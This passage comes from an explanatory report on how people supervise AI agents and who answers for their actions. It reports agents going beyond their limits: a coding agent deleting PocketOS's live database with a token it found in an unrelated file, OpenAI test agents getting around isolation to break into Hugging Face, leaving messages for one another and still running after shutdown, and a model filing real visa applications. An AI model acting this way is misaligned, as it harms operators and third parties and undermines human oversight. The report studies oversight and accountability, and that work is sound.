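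But most actions don't need a check, because an agent that opens a file or runs a search can usually do little harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions in a large sample from its customers' agents were irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. If the same share applied to the four agents above, they would take an irreversible action about once every five minutes, and checking them all would take the supervisor about six minutes an hour. One person could manage that if something reliably picked out the irreversible actions.

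Limits set in advance reduce the work further, because nobody has to watch for things the agent cannot do. OpenAI describes a configuration that restricts Codex, its coding agent, to reading files or writing in designated folders. The shop owner could give her agent a list of approved suppliers and a payment card with a low spending cap, and then watch only for bad orders within those limits.

In one respect the formula is too generous. It counts every check as a success, whether or not the supervisor would notice a mistake.

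### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic's February study measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn, though that figure has since fallen somewhat.

People gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval prompts about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which it considers effective so long as users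 are "in a position to intervene when it matters".

That reading is plausible, but the figures don't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic did not count the harmful actions that users watched and did not stop.

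The same study classified 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, so people were less involved where mistakes are probably harder to spot. These are rough estimates, because a Claude model did the classifying, one action at a time, and privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Some customers may also have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic could not see it.

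By the summer, approval prompts in Claude Code seemed to be almost a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of them and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Yet when the agent presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. People may give plans more thought because a plan covers the whole task, while a prompt may cover only a single command.

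Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Until April 2026, users of OpenAI's Codex had to choose between frequent approval prompts and an unattended mode with full access (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). OpenAI then added an option in which a second agent reviews any action that would take the first one outside its restricted workspace. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it examines. It sees a different selection of actions from Anthropic's users, but its high approval rate likewise does not show that it is failing to check them.

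Other trends are making supervision harder. OpenAI reports that Codex users increasingly run several tasks in parallel, which raises *k*. It also reports that the number of individual users who are not software developers grew 137-fold after August 2025. Many of them presumably need longer than a programmer to check code, if they can check it at all, which raises *t*.

Agents are also taking on larger tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

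A supervisor may therefore receive at once work that would have taken a person more than three working days. The model fails about half the time on tasks of that length, so someone has to check whether this attempt failed. Checking may be harder at work than in METR's tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR also bases its timings on skilled people who are new to the project, so someone who already knew it might need less than 27 hours.

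### Can people spot a dangerous command?

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

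Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the older experiments on people who watch a machine while busy with something else.

Anthropic tested the same dangerous commands on its "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the person had approved. Of the 116 it missed, people blocked only six.

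The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so the study may understate how carefully people guard their own data. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since it says business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Its evidence from real use is weaker because users were not assigned to manual approval or auto mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

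Even with these reservations, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous. In its consumer terms, Anthropic expects customers to confirm an agent's actions themselves, but people who could do so in the company's own test failed about six times in seven.

Making auto mode the default was therefore a sensible response. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is much more realistic because it involves far fewer actions. But if auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. The user may not have looked at a prompt for hours and has to take over just when something seems to be going wrong, the situation Bainbridge described in 1983.

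### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

A programmer can usually recognise a dangerous command by reading it, but other mistakes look like good work. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology team that tests agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. They describe three ways to supervise an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it while it runs, and steering it beforehand. Each proved difficult even for these experts, whose job was to find the agents' mistakes.

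One task used data from videos of fruit flies as a small light went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across all the flies. It produced a tidy file with figures in the range the team had decided to accept. When the scientists reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The figures were in range only because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

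The audit worked only because the team examined the method as well as the result. Examining the method can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Someone with a map and a list of birthplaces might answer the question in less time than it takes to read the messages.

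An expert who knows what to look for can monitor more quickly. Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates these legs, so if the lines didn't alternate, he would know that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A plot like this makes *t* in the formula very small.

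But the plot might not show an error of a single video frame. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this will shift every label by one frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible, but each label may describe the wrong moment.

Steering the agent beforehand meant deciding how much to tell it. A minimal prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, so the agent had to work out the method itself. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. The agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt in one small experiment, but the maximal prompt cost more to run, and Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that so much help could "smuggle a solution" into the test. Outside a laboratory, an operator who writes detailed instructions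 may end up doing much of the work they wanted to delegate, as the shop owner might if she had to list every way a lamp can be unsafe.

These cases come from one laboratory that was looking for failures, and Passi and Singh do not estimate how often agents make such mistakes. They recommend that providers show users a few cues that matter for the task instead of a complete log. Ryo's plot is a good example, but he could design it because he knew how flies walk. A provider selling one agent to biologists, shopkeepers and accountants would have to find suitable cues for each group.

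### Does anyone remain responsible when agents outpace people?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that beyond a certain speed nobody can be responsible for an agent's individual decisions. They compare the rate at which decisions arrive for approval (*G*) with the rate at which a person can properly verify them (*H*). In their example with four agents, 24 decisions arrive each minute and a person can verify two.

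Reviewers can understand what they approve as long as *G* is no greater than *H*. When *G* is far greater, they start to rely on substitutes for understanding, such as a passed automated test, and approval becomes a formality. Romanchuk and Bondar define a responsibility vacuum as a decision that has taken effect although nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. By capacity, they mean being able to work out, in the time available, what the decision was based on and how it might fail.

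The usual response to bad changes is to add more automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar think this makes the vacuum worse, because busy reviewers turn to whatever is quickest to read. With more passing tests to look at, they look less at the code itself and gradually become less able to judge it.

Romanchuk and Bondar present no data and write that their argument needs none, since the vacuum follows from their assumptions. They suppose that every decision needs an individual's approval, that nobody is responsible for a batch of decisions as a whole, and that the organisation values speed over careful checking. An organisation can change any of these conditions. It could slow its agents down, or make someone responsible for the whole system, which Romanchuk and Bondar suggest. In the shop, the owner would then answer for the spending limit and the list of suppliers, and nobody would claim that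 the assistant had assessed every lamp.

Romanchuk and Bondar also limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. If the share of agent actions that are irreversible is close to Anthropic's figure of 0.8%, one person could still review those actions for several agents, provided the product identified them correctly. The responsibility vacuum may therefore be easier to avoid than they suggest.

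In Anthropic's test, software caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The test measured prevention, while Romanchuk and Bondar are concerned with whether anyone understood what they approved, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict their view of automated checks. A company that adopts auto mode could have fewer accidents but also fewer employees who can explain those that happen.

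### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company Railway held the data. PocketOS was the operator. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an angry account the next day.

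Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it had a problem with its login details, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a token, a key that lets software act on an account, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete data. In nine seconds, one request removed the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

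Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes in a public post on X. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, so Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday, he announced that Railway had recovered everything within 30 minutes of Cooper stepping in (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News).

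Crane blamed Cursor, which he said advertised protection against destructive commands, and Railway, which he said deleted live data without asking for confirmation. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a token with full permissions had used an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib reports no reply from either.

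Railway published its own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same instruction directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. It recovered the data from separate disaster backups kept at another site. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says customers could create narrower ones, though he concedes that Railway "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

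Judged by the four conditions of oversight, PocketOS was poorly placed to oversee the agent once it had started. Crane did not know what the token allowed the agent to do. The company's written rules did not stop the agent, and nine seconds was too short for anyone to intervene.

An approval prompt might have helped. Crane does not mention whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, which matters for judging how much the company could have prevented. Even with a prompt, a supervisor could have seen that the agent was about to delete something but not that it was the live database, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers.

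Crane also printed a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. Passi and Singh report that explanations generated after the fact are often inaccurate or incomplete, so the confession is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the agent. It does support Crane's more general point that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that firm limits have to be built into the systems the agent can reach.

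PocketOS could have done more beforehand, above all by keeping a recent copy of its data with another company. That would have required no understanding of AI, and it would also have protected PocketOS against a fire or a careless employee. Railway's documentation did state that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane considered the warning buried. PocketOS could also have kept its tokens where the agent could not find them. But only Railway could delay the deletion, and it added the delay within days, which suggests that this was not especially hard.

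### Nine weeks at OpenAI

A small company like PocketOS cannot inspect the internal workings of the agents it uses. OpenAI could, and it also had specialist security staff, but in the summer of 2026 it still lost control of agents it was running for its own research.

During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, the agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human directed these actions and that the tests ran with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

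*Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article, uses OpenAI's disclosures to trace several warnings the company received. On 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission and leaving messages where other agents could find them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Another alert on 5 July revealed a more serious breach of OpenAI's systems. The company made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

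About 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI received another alert on the 19th, began stopping tests that day and connected its own agents to the breach on the 20th. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it shut down the research models on the 23rd but found a last copy still running on the 29th, 64 days after the first warning.

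Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, more than anyone could have followed as they were sent. Reading them at half a minute each would take one person about 583 hours. OpenAI reasonably concludes that it needs safeguards that work as fast as the agents do.

But OpenAI didn't need to read every message to know that something was wrong. It had the first sign more than six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, and it could have stopped the tests at any point. Some of the failure was organisational, because the people with the power to act on the problem had not seen it. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand how significant it was, although a team had seen signs of it in May.

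In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first treated the breach mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable strategies because their tasks were so hard. OpenAI had built the models and could inspect their recorded reasoning, but it still needed an investigation to establish this, so it would be unrealistic to expect a customer to work it out from an activity log.

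Sources disagree about how much control OpenAI could have had over its agents. News reports such as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) described models that "went rogue", much as Cooper had described the agent at PocketOS. Nguyen and colleagues object that this language makes ordinary management failures look like the independent acts of a machine, and write that there is no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled the agents.

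That goes a little too far, because OpenAI did tighten its controls in early July, and the agents found a way around the new ones almost at once. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that most of the invited witnesses at a Senate hearing on 30 September agreed that developers will eventually be unable to control advanced systems. In July 2026, however, OpenAI could still switch the agents off, though it had trouble keeping them within limits while they ran.

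OpenAI could also have reduced the danger before the tests began by isolating the agents more thoroughly and deciding which warnings would automatically stop a test. It has since promised stronger isolation and tighter restrictions on internet access. The decision to resume testing on 7 July did not depend on anyone keeping up with the agents. OpenAI made it two days after a serious alert and three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

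## What have regulators said about responsibility for an agent's actions?

A disclaimer divides responsibility between a provider and an operator, but it does not bind regulators, who can pursue either for breaking the law. Public bodies in several countries have said they hold a person or organisation responsible for what an automated system does, but they differ over whether anyone must ensure that this party can oversee the system. US officials have mostly discussed who should answer for harm, while British regulators tell businesses to supervise their agents. The EU has passed a law that also requires some providers to build systems that people can supervise.

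### The FTC and the man with the hammer

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. He said he would resist the idea that agents "break loose" and have wills of their own. He called agents tools and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" ought to suffer the consequences (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*).

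These remarks have no legal force because no rule, statute or court decision backs them (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Ferguson had also told lawmakers in April that the FTC should not be an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). But his view still matters to companies because he leads the agency that decides which of them to investigate.

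It is less clear whether Ferguson would hold the provider or the operator responsible. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports his suggestion that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests and the agents hack somebody. In those tests, the same company is both provider and operator, so he did not have to choose between them. In the homeware shop example, the owner gave the instruction, but the provider designed the tool that picked the supplier.

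Others have extended his argument in opposite directions. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), a blog post for a training company, concludes that whoever gave the instruction is responsible, and that this is often the operator's own staff. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make "the creators" liable for what they build. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that found it unclear whether a model's builder or its business customer should take the blame.

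Ferguson's record suggests he would be reluctant to hold providers responsible for everything their customers do. In 2024, when he was an ordinary commissioner, he dissented from an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. As Brinsa explains, Ferguson thought the provider of a product with lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law with it. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) takes this as a sign that the agency will not broadly restrict AI tools just because somebody could misuse them.

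On the day of his Rytr dissent, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. He therefore seems most likely to pursue a provider for false claims, or for harm done by agents it ran itself. Neither situation includes an honest customer whose agent makes a bad decision that nobody intended.

Ferguson also said in Austin that in many cases where companies reported losing control of an agent, audit trails showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". This is only partly true of the incidents described so far. OpenAI did set its agents hacking tasks, but says no human directed them to break into Hugging Face. PocketOS gave its agent written safety rules, which the agent broke. A hammer is more like Matthias's candle than like these agents, because it rarely does anything its user would not expect.

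Brinsa has a better argument for Ferguson's conclusion. An agent can make its own plan, but it can act only through access that people have given it. In Brinsa's example, an employee asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent emails somebody's private details to a stranger, the employee's request explains very little. The employer and the developer each made the disclosure possible, and an investigator would have to ask what each knew and could have prevented.

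### The inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and METR

On 30 September, a senior FTC official said that the agency would demand information and testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used METR to investigate incidents involving their agents. The Milwaukee Sun calls the inquiry the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC had opened the inquiry earlier in the year, before Ferguson's appearance in Austin.

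The FTC sent its first demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each was more than 50 pages long. Such a demand helps the agency gather evidence before a possible lawsuit and does not mean it has found a violation. The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents and safeguards. It can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so it could compare what a provider advertised with what the provider knew. A warning in the terms of service would be part of that comparison but might not excuse a misleading advertisement.

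Ferguson's interest in audit trails could also affect operators. In the opinion column *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan argues that this interest creates a "de facto federal standard", under which businesses will need permanent logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and which limits applied. That is a lot to infer from a conference interview. Good logs would make an agent's actions easier to account for, but Ferguson did not say that anyone must be able to stop the agent in time.

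### The White House message to AI companies

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October fits Ferguson's description poorly, because one of the company's models applied for visas without being told to. The model had been told to complete a US government form and was supposed to use a practice copy. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

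The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that Ferguson helps to lead, responded with a statement on 9 October. It told all AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to "remedy any and all harm", and described this as "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reprints the statement in full.

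The statement's legal force is doubtful. As Curi and colleagues note, it mentions a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading AI companies but sets no penalty for companies that don't report. The task force has since put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. The day after his appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

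The task force holds AI companies responsible and does not mention the businesses that use their models. Its wording could still cover accidents at those businesses. For example, when an agent running Anthropic's model deleted PocketOS's data, that was arguably an incident "involving" the model. If the task force meant to include such cases, providers would have to report them and remedy the damage, even though their terms make the customer responsible. But the incident that prompted the statement happened in Anthropic's own testing, and a provider may never hear about most accidents at its customers' businesses.

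The task force expects companies to adopt "concrete safeguards" to keep a failure from happening again. It does not specify what those safeguards should be, or ask for any that would help a customer supervise an agent.

### A model law on contracts that software makes

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts laws for countries to adopt. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, from July 2024, covers contracts that people form or perform through automated systems, including AI. It has no legal force until a country enacts it, and a country can change the text first.

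Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom an automated system's action is attributed. If they have not, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. If the shop's agent orders lamps, the order is the shop's. The owner cannot escape the contract by arguing that software placed the order, whether or not she was able to supervise the software.

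Under an exception in Article 8, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the agent orders 10,000 lamps instead of 100. If the maker knows that the shop has one small branch and has never ordered more than 100 of anything, the owner has a good argument that the maker cannot hold her to the order. If the maker has never dealt with her before and often receives orders of that size, she probably has to take the lamps.

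This is a sensible compromise between two businesses, because the maker usually cannot see inside the shop's agent but can notice an absurd order. However, it protects an operator only from mistakes that the other business could recognize. It would not cover an order for an ordinary number of unsafe lamps at a plausible price, although the shop's owner is no better able to catch that mistake than an absurd order.

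The model law also covers only the relationship between the parties to the contract, so it does not determine whether the owner can recover the price of 10,000 lamps from the company that supplied her agent.

### The CMA's employee comparison

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026 for businesses whose agents deal with customers. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent does "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

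The guidance explains binding consumer law but does not create new duties. A business that breaks that law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

The comparison with employees still helps customers even though vicarious liability does not extend to AI agents, because consumer law places the duty directly on the business. If a shop's AI agent tells a customer that she cannot return a faulty kettle, the shop has misinformed her, and nobody needs to show that the software was at fault.

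The CMA sets out four practical steps:

- Tell: inform customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and do not exaggerate what the agent can do.
- Train: decide what data and prompts the agent needs to respect customers' rights, and test it before use. If somebody else supplies the agent, check that they have done this.
- Monitor: regularly check that the agent is getting the right results and complying with the law, with a "human in the loop" who actively checks its decisions.
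- Refine: fix problems quickly, for instance by changing the prompts, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

These steps touch on all four conditions of oversight. Testing gives the business some knowledge of the agent, monitoring lets it observe what the agent does, and changing the prompts gives it some control. Acting quickly lets it intervene, though often only after the first few customers have had a bad experience.

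The CMA's worked examples describe a less demanding kind of "human in the loop" than a person approving every decision, which would be unrealistic for an agent that answers thousands of queries. For an agent that handles refunds, "someone with appropriate experience" should regularly review its exchanges with customers and check, for example, that it applies the right time limits. If the agent keeps ignoring the company's extended returns policy, the business should change its prompts and workflows. One person could do this review by reading a sample of conversations every week.

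That person cannot fix every problem. A better prompt may not stop an agent from inventing a returns policy, since a model can ignore its instructions. The business can then ask its supplier for help, restrict the agent to simpler questions or switch it off. The CMA suggests that businesses use the guidance in discussions with suppliers, but it does not tell suppliers to provide test results, readable logs or settings that work. A large retailer can probably insist on these before it signs a contract, but the shop owner, who accepted standard terms online, probably cannot.

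Even so, the CMA has good reason to hold the business responsible first. A customer who cannot return a kettle knows which shop sold it but not which company supplied the agent. The shop also chose to have the agent answer customers, and if it cannot check those answers, it can still have a person handle returns.

### UK data protection and the duties of suppliers

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The report explores future issues and is not legally binding, though data protection law is. *When AI Acts* (Chan, 2026), a lawyer's summary of work by the ICO and another regulator, quotes the ICO's statement that organisations "remain responsible" for the compliance of agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". This statement covers providers as well as operators.

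Data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. The two can have quite different duties. The ICO warns that these roles are hard to assign when one company supplies the model, another the software that directs it, and others the tools and data it draws on.

Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. A processor must also give the controller the information needed to demonstrate that compliance, and must allow audits. So if the shop's agent handles customers' addresses and its provider counts as a processor, the owner has a legal right to some of the information she needs to oversee the provider's work. If the provider is a controller in its own right, she can't rely on that rule.

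The right to audit still has limited use. An audit might show where the agent sent a customer's address, but it would not help the owner judge a lamp supplier. The right also does little for someone who lacks the time or expertise to carry out an audit.

The ICO also stresses decisions people make before an agent starts work. Chan quotes its view that choices about which data and tools an agent can reach, and about the controls around it, "really matter". At PocketOS, for instance, a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion.

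The CMA and the ICO belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, as do the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. The forum published a joint paper on agentic AI on 31 March 2026. Its members coordinate their work but keep their separate powers, so the paper does not create duties that a court could enforce. Chan expects more coordinated activity, and the ICO is developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which should carry more weight than its report.

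### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority pays more attention to whether human oversight works. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is voluntary, but organisations that ignore it are still accountable for their agents under existing law. The framework is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

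The framework recommends first limiting what an agent can reach and how much it can do alone, then choosing checkpoints where a person must approve an action, particularly one that is high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as deleting data or making a payment. It recommends short, easy-to-understand approval requests instead of long logs, as well as training supervisors to recognise common failures and auditing whether their oversight remains effective.

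Much of this fits the evidence on how people supervise machines. Irreversible actions are rare, so a few well-placed checkpoints could cover most of them without exhausting the reviewer. An audit could copy Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. The shop owner might occasionally slip an obviously bad order into the approval prompts her assistant reviews, to see whether he rejects it. If he approved most of them, she would know his approval offered little protection, and she could change the system before a real order went wrong.

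The framework also recognises Bainbridge's concern that people lose skills when machines take over their work. It encourages organisations to give staff enough training and experience to keep the basic skills of their jobs.

The framework's weakness is that it leaves nearly all of this to the deploying organisation. It advises organisations to settle in their contracts which responsibilities belong to outside suppliers. That is reasonable advice for a bank, but a small business cannot redesign its agent's approval prompt or rewrite the provider's terms. Because the framework is voluntary, a provider that offers poor controls breaks no rule in it.

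### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the legal work of oversight between the provider and the deployer, its term for a professional operator. Article 14 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems. They must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

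- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build these measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer to take. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

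Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use and, as Hennis explains, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also give those people the support they need, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious enough risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses.

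If these rules covered the homeware shop, a regulator could ask the provider why the approval prompt showed only a price and a quantity, and ask the owner why she had left approval to an assistant who was busy serving customers. Neither could answer just by saying that a human had approved the order.

The rules have limits even where they apply. Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias only partly protects them from it, and a stop button would not have saved PocketOS's data. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively. Its effect will depend largely on whether regulators accept a list of features as evidence or ask providers to show that ordinary supervisors catch mistakes.

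### Agents outside the EU's oversight rules

Most of the agents discussed so far would not count as high-risk. The category covers systems for certain sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. An agent that orders lamps, writes software or books a holiday normally falls outside it. Systems for the sensitive uses can also fall outside it if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks and do not profile people.

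A general-purpose agent can become high-risk when someone uses it differently. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way can become its provider. For example, a company might buy an agent for office work and then use it to rank job applicants. If the company became the provider, it would have to meet the design requirements in Article 14, even though it did not design the agent.

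The original provider must normally supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the company with a provider's duties but no help from the original provider. This is harsh, but the company can avoid it by reading the restriction and buying a product intended for recruitment.

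None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally scheduled them to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but an amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Operators are already accepting responsibility for their agents under contracts, at least a year before the EU will require any provider to design its high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

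### Private users and shared losses

These documents address different people, and many operators are not among them.

| Document | Legal force | Whom it addresses | Who should make oversight possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson's remarks | None | Mainly AI developers | Not addressed |
| White House statement | Unclear, with no stated penalty | AI companies | AI companies, after an incident |
| UNCITRAL model law | None until a country enacts it | Parties to a contract | Not addressed |
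| CMA guidance | Explains binding law | Businesses dealing with consumers | The business |
| ICO report | Explains binding law | Organisations handling personal data | The organisation, with help from any processor |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Organisations deploying agents | Mainly the deploying organisation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding, but postponed | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Both |

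These rules offer little guidance to someone who runs a personal agent. The CMA's guidance protects people who deal with a business's agent but does not cover what they owe when their own agent makes a mistake. The EU AI Act's duties for deployers do not cover private use, and UK data protection law exempts purely personal or household activities. If a country enacted the UNCITRAL model law in a form that covered consumers, a purchase by a private person's agent could count as that person's own. The subscriber whose agent sent $50,000 to a stranger would still have to rely on the bank, the contract and the general law.

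These exemptions mostly spare private users from duties designed for organisations, which seems right. But they also mean nobody has to give private users the means of oversight that Article 14 requires for a recruiter or a bank. Private users are often both operator and supervisor, and they are among the people least able to get better controls themselves.

Businesses have clearer duties, but they can't be sure how much of a loss their provider should bear, because a regulator can hold an operator responsible without deciding that. Hennis imagines a sales team that lets an agent merge duplicate customer records. The agent merges the records of two different people, and one customer's history disappears. Hennis would hold the developer responsible for any fault in the merging process, and the sales team responsible for giving the agent write access without a review step. This is a sensible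 way to think about who could have prevented the loss, but none of the regulators has set a rule for dividing the cost this way.

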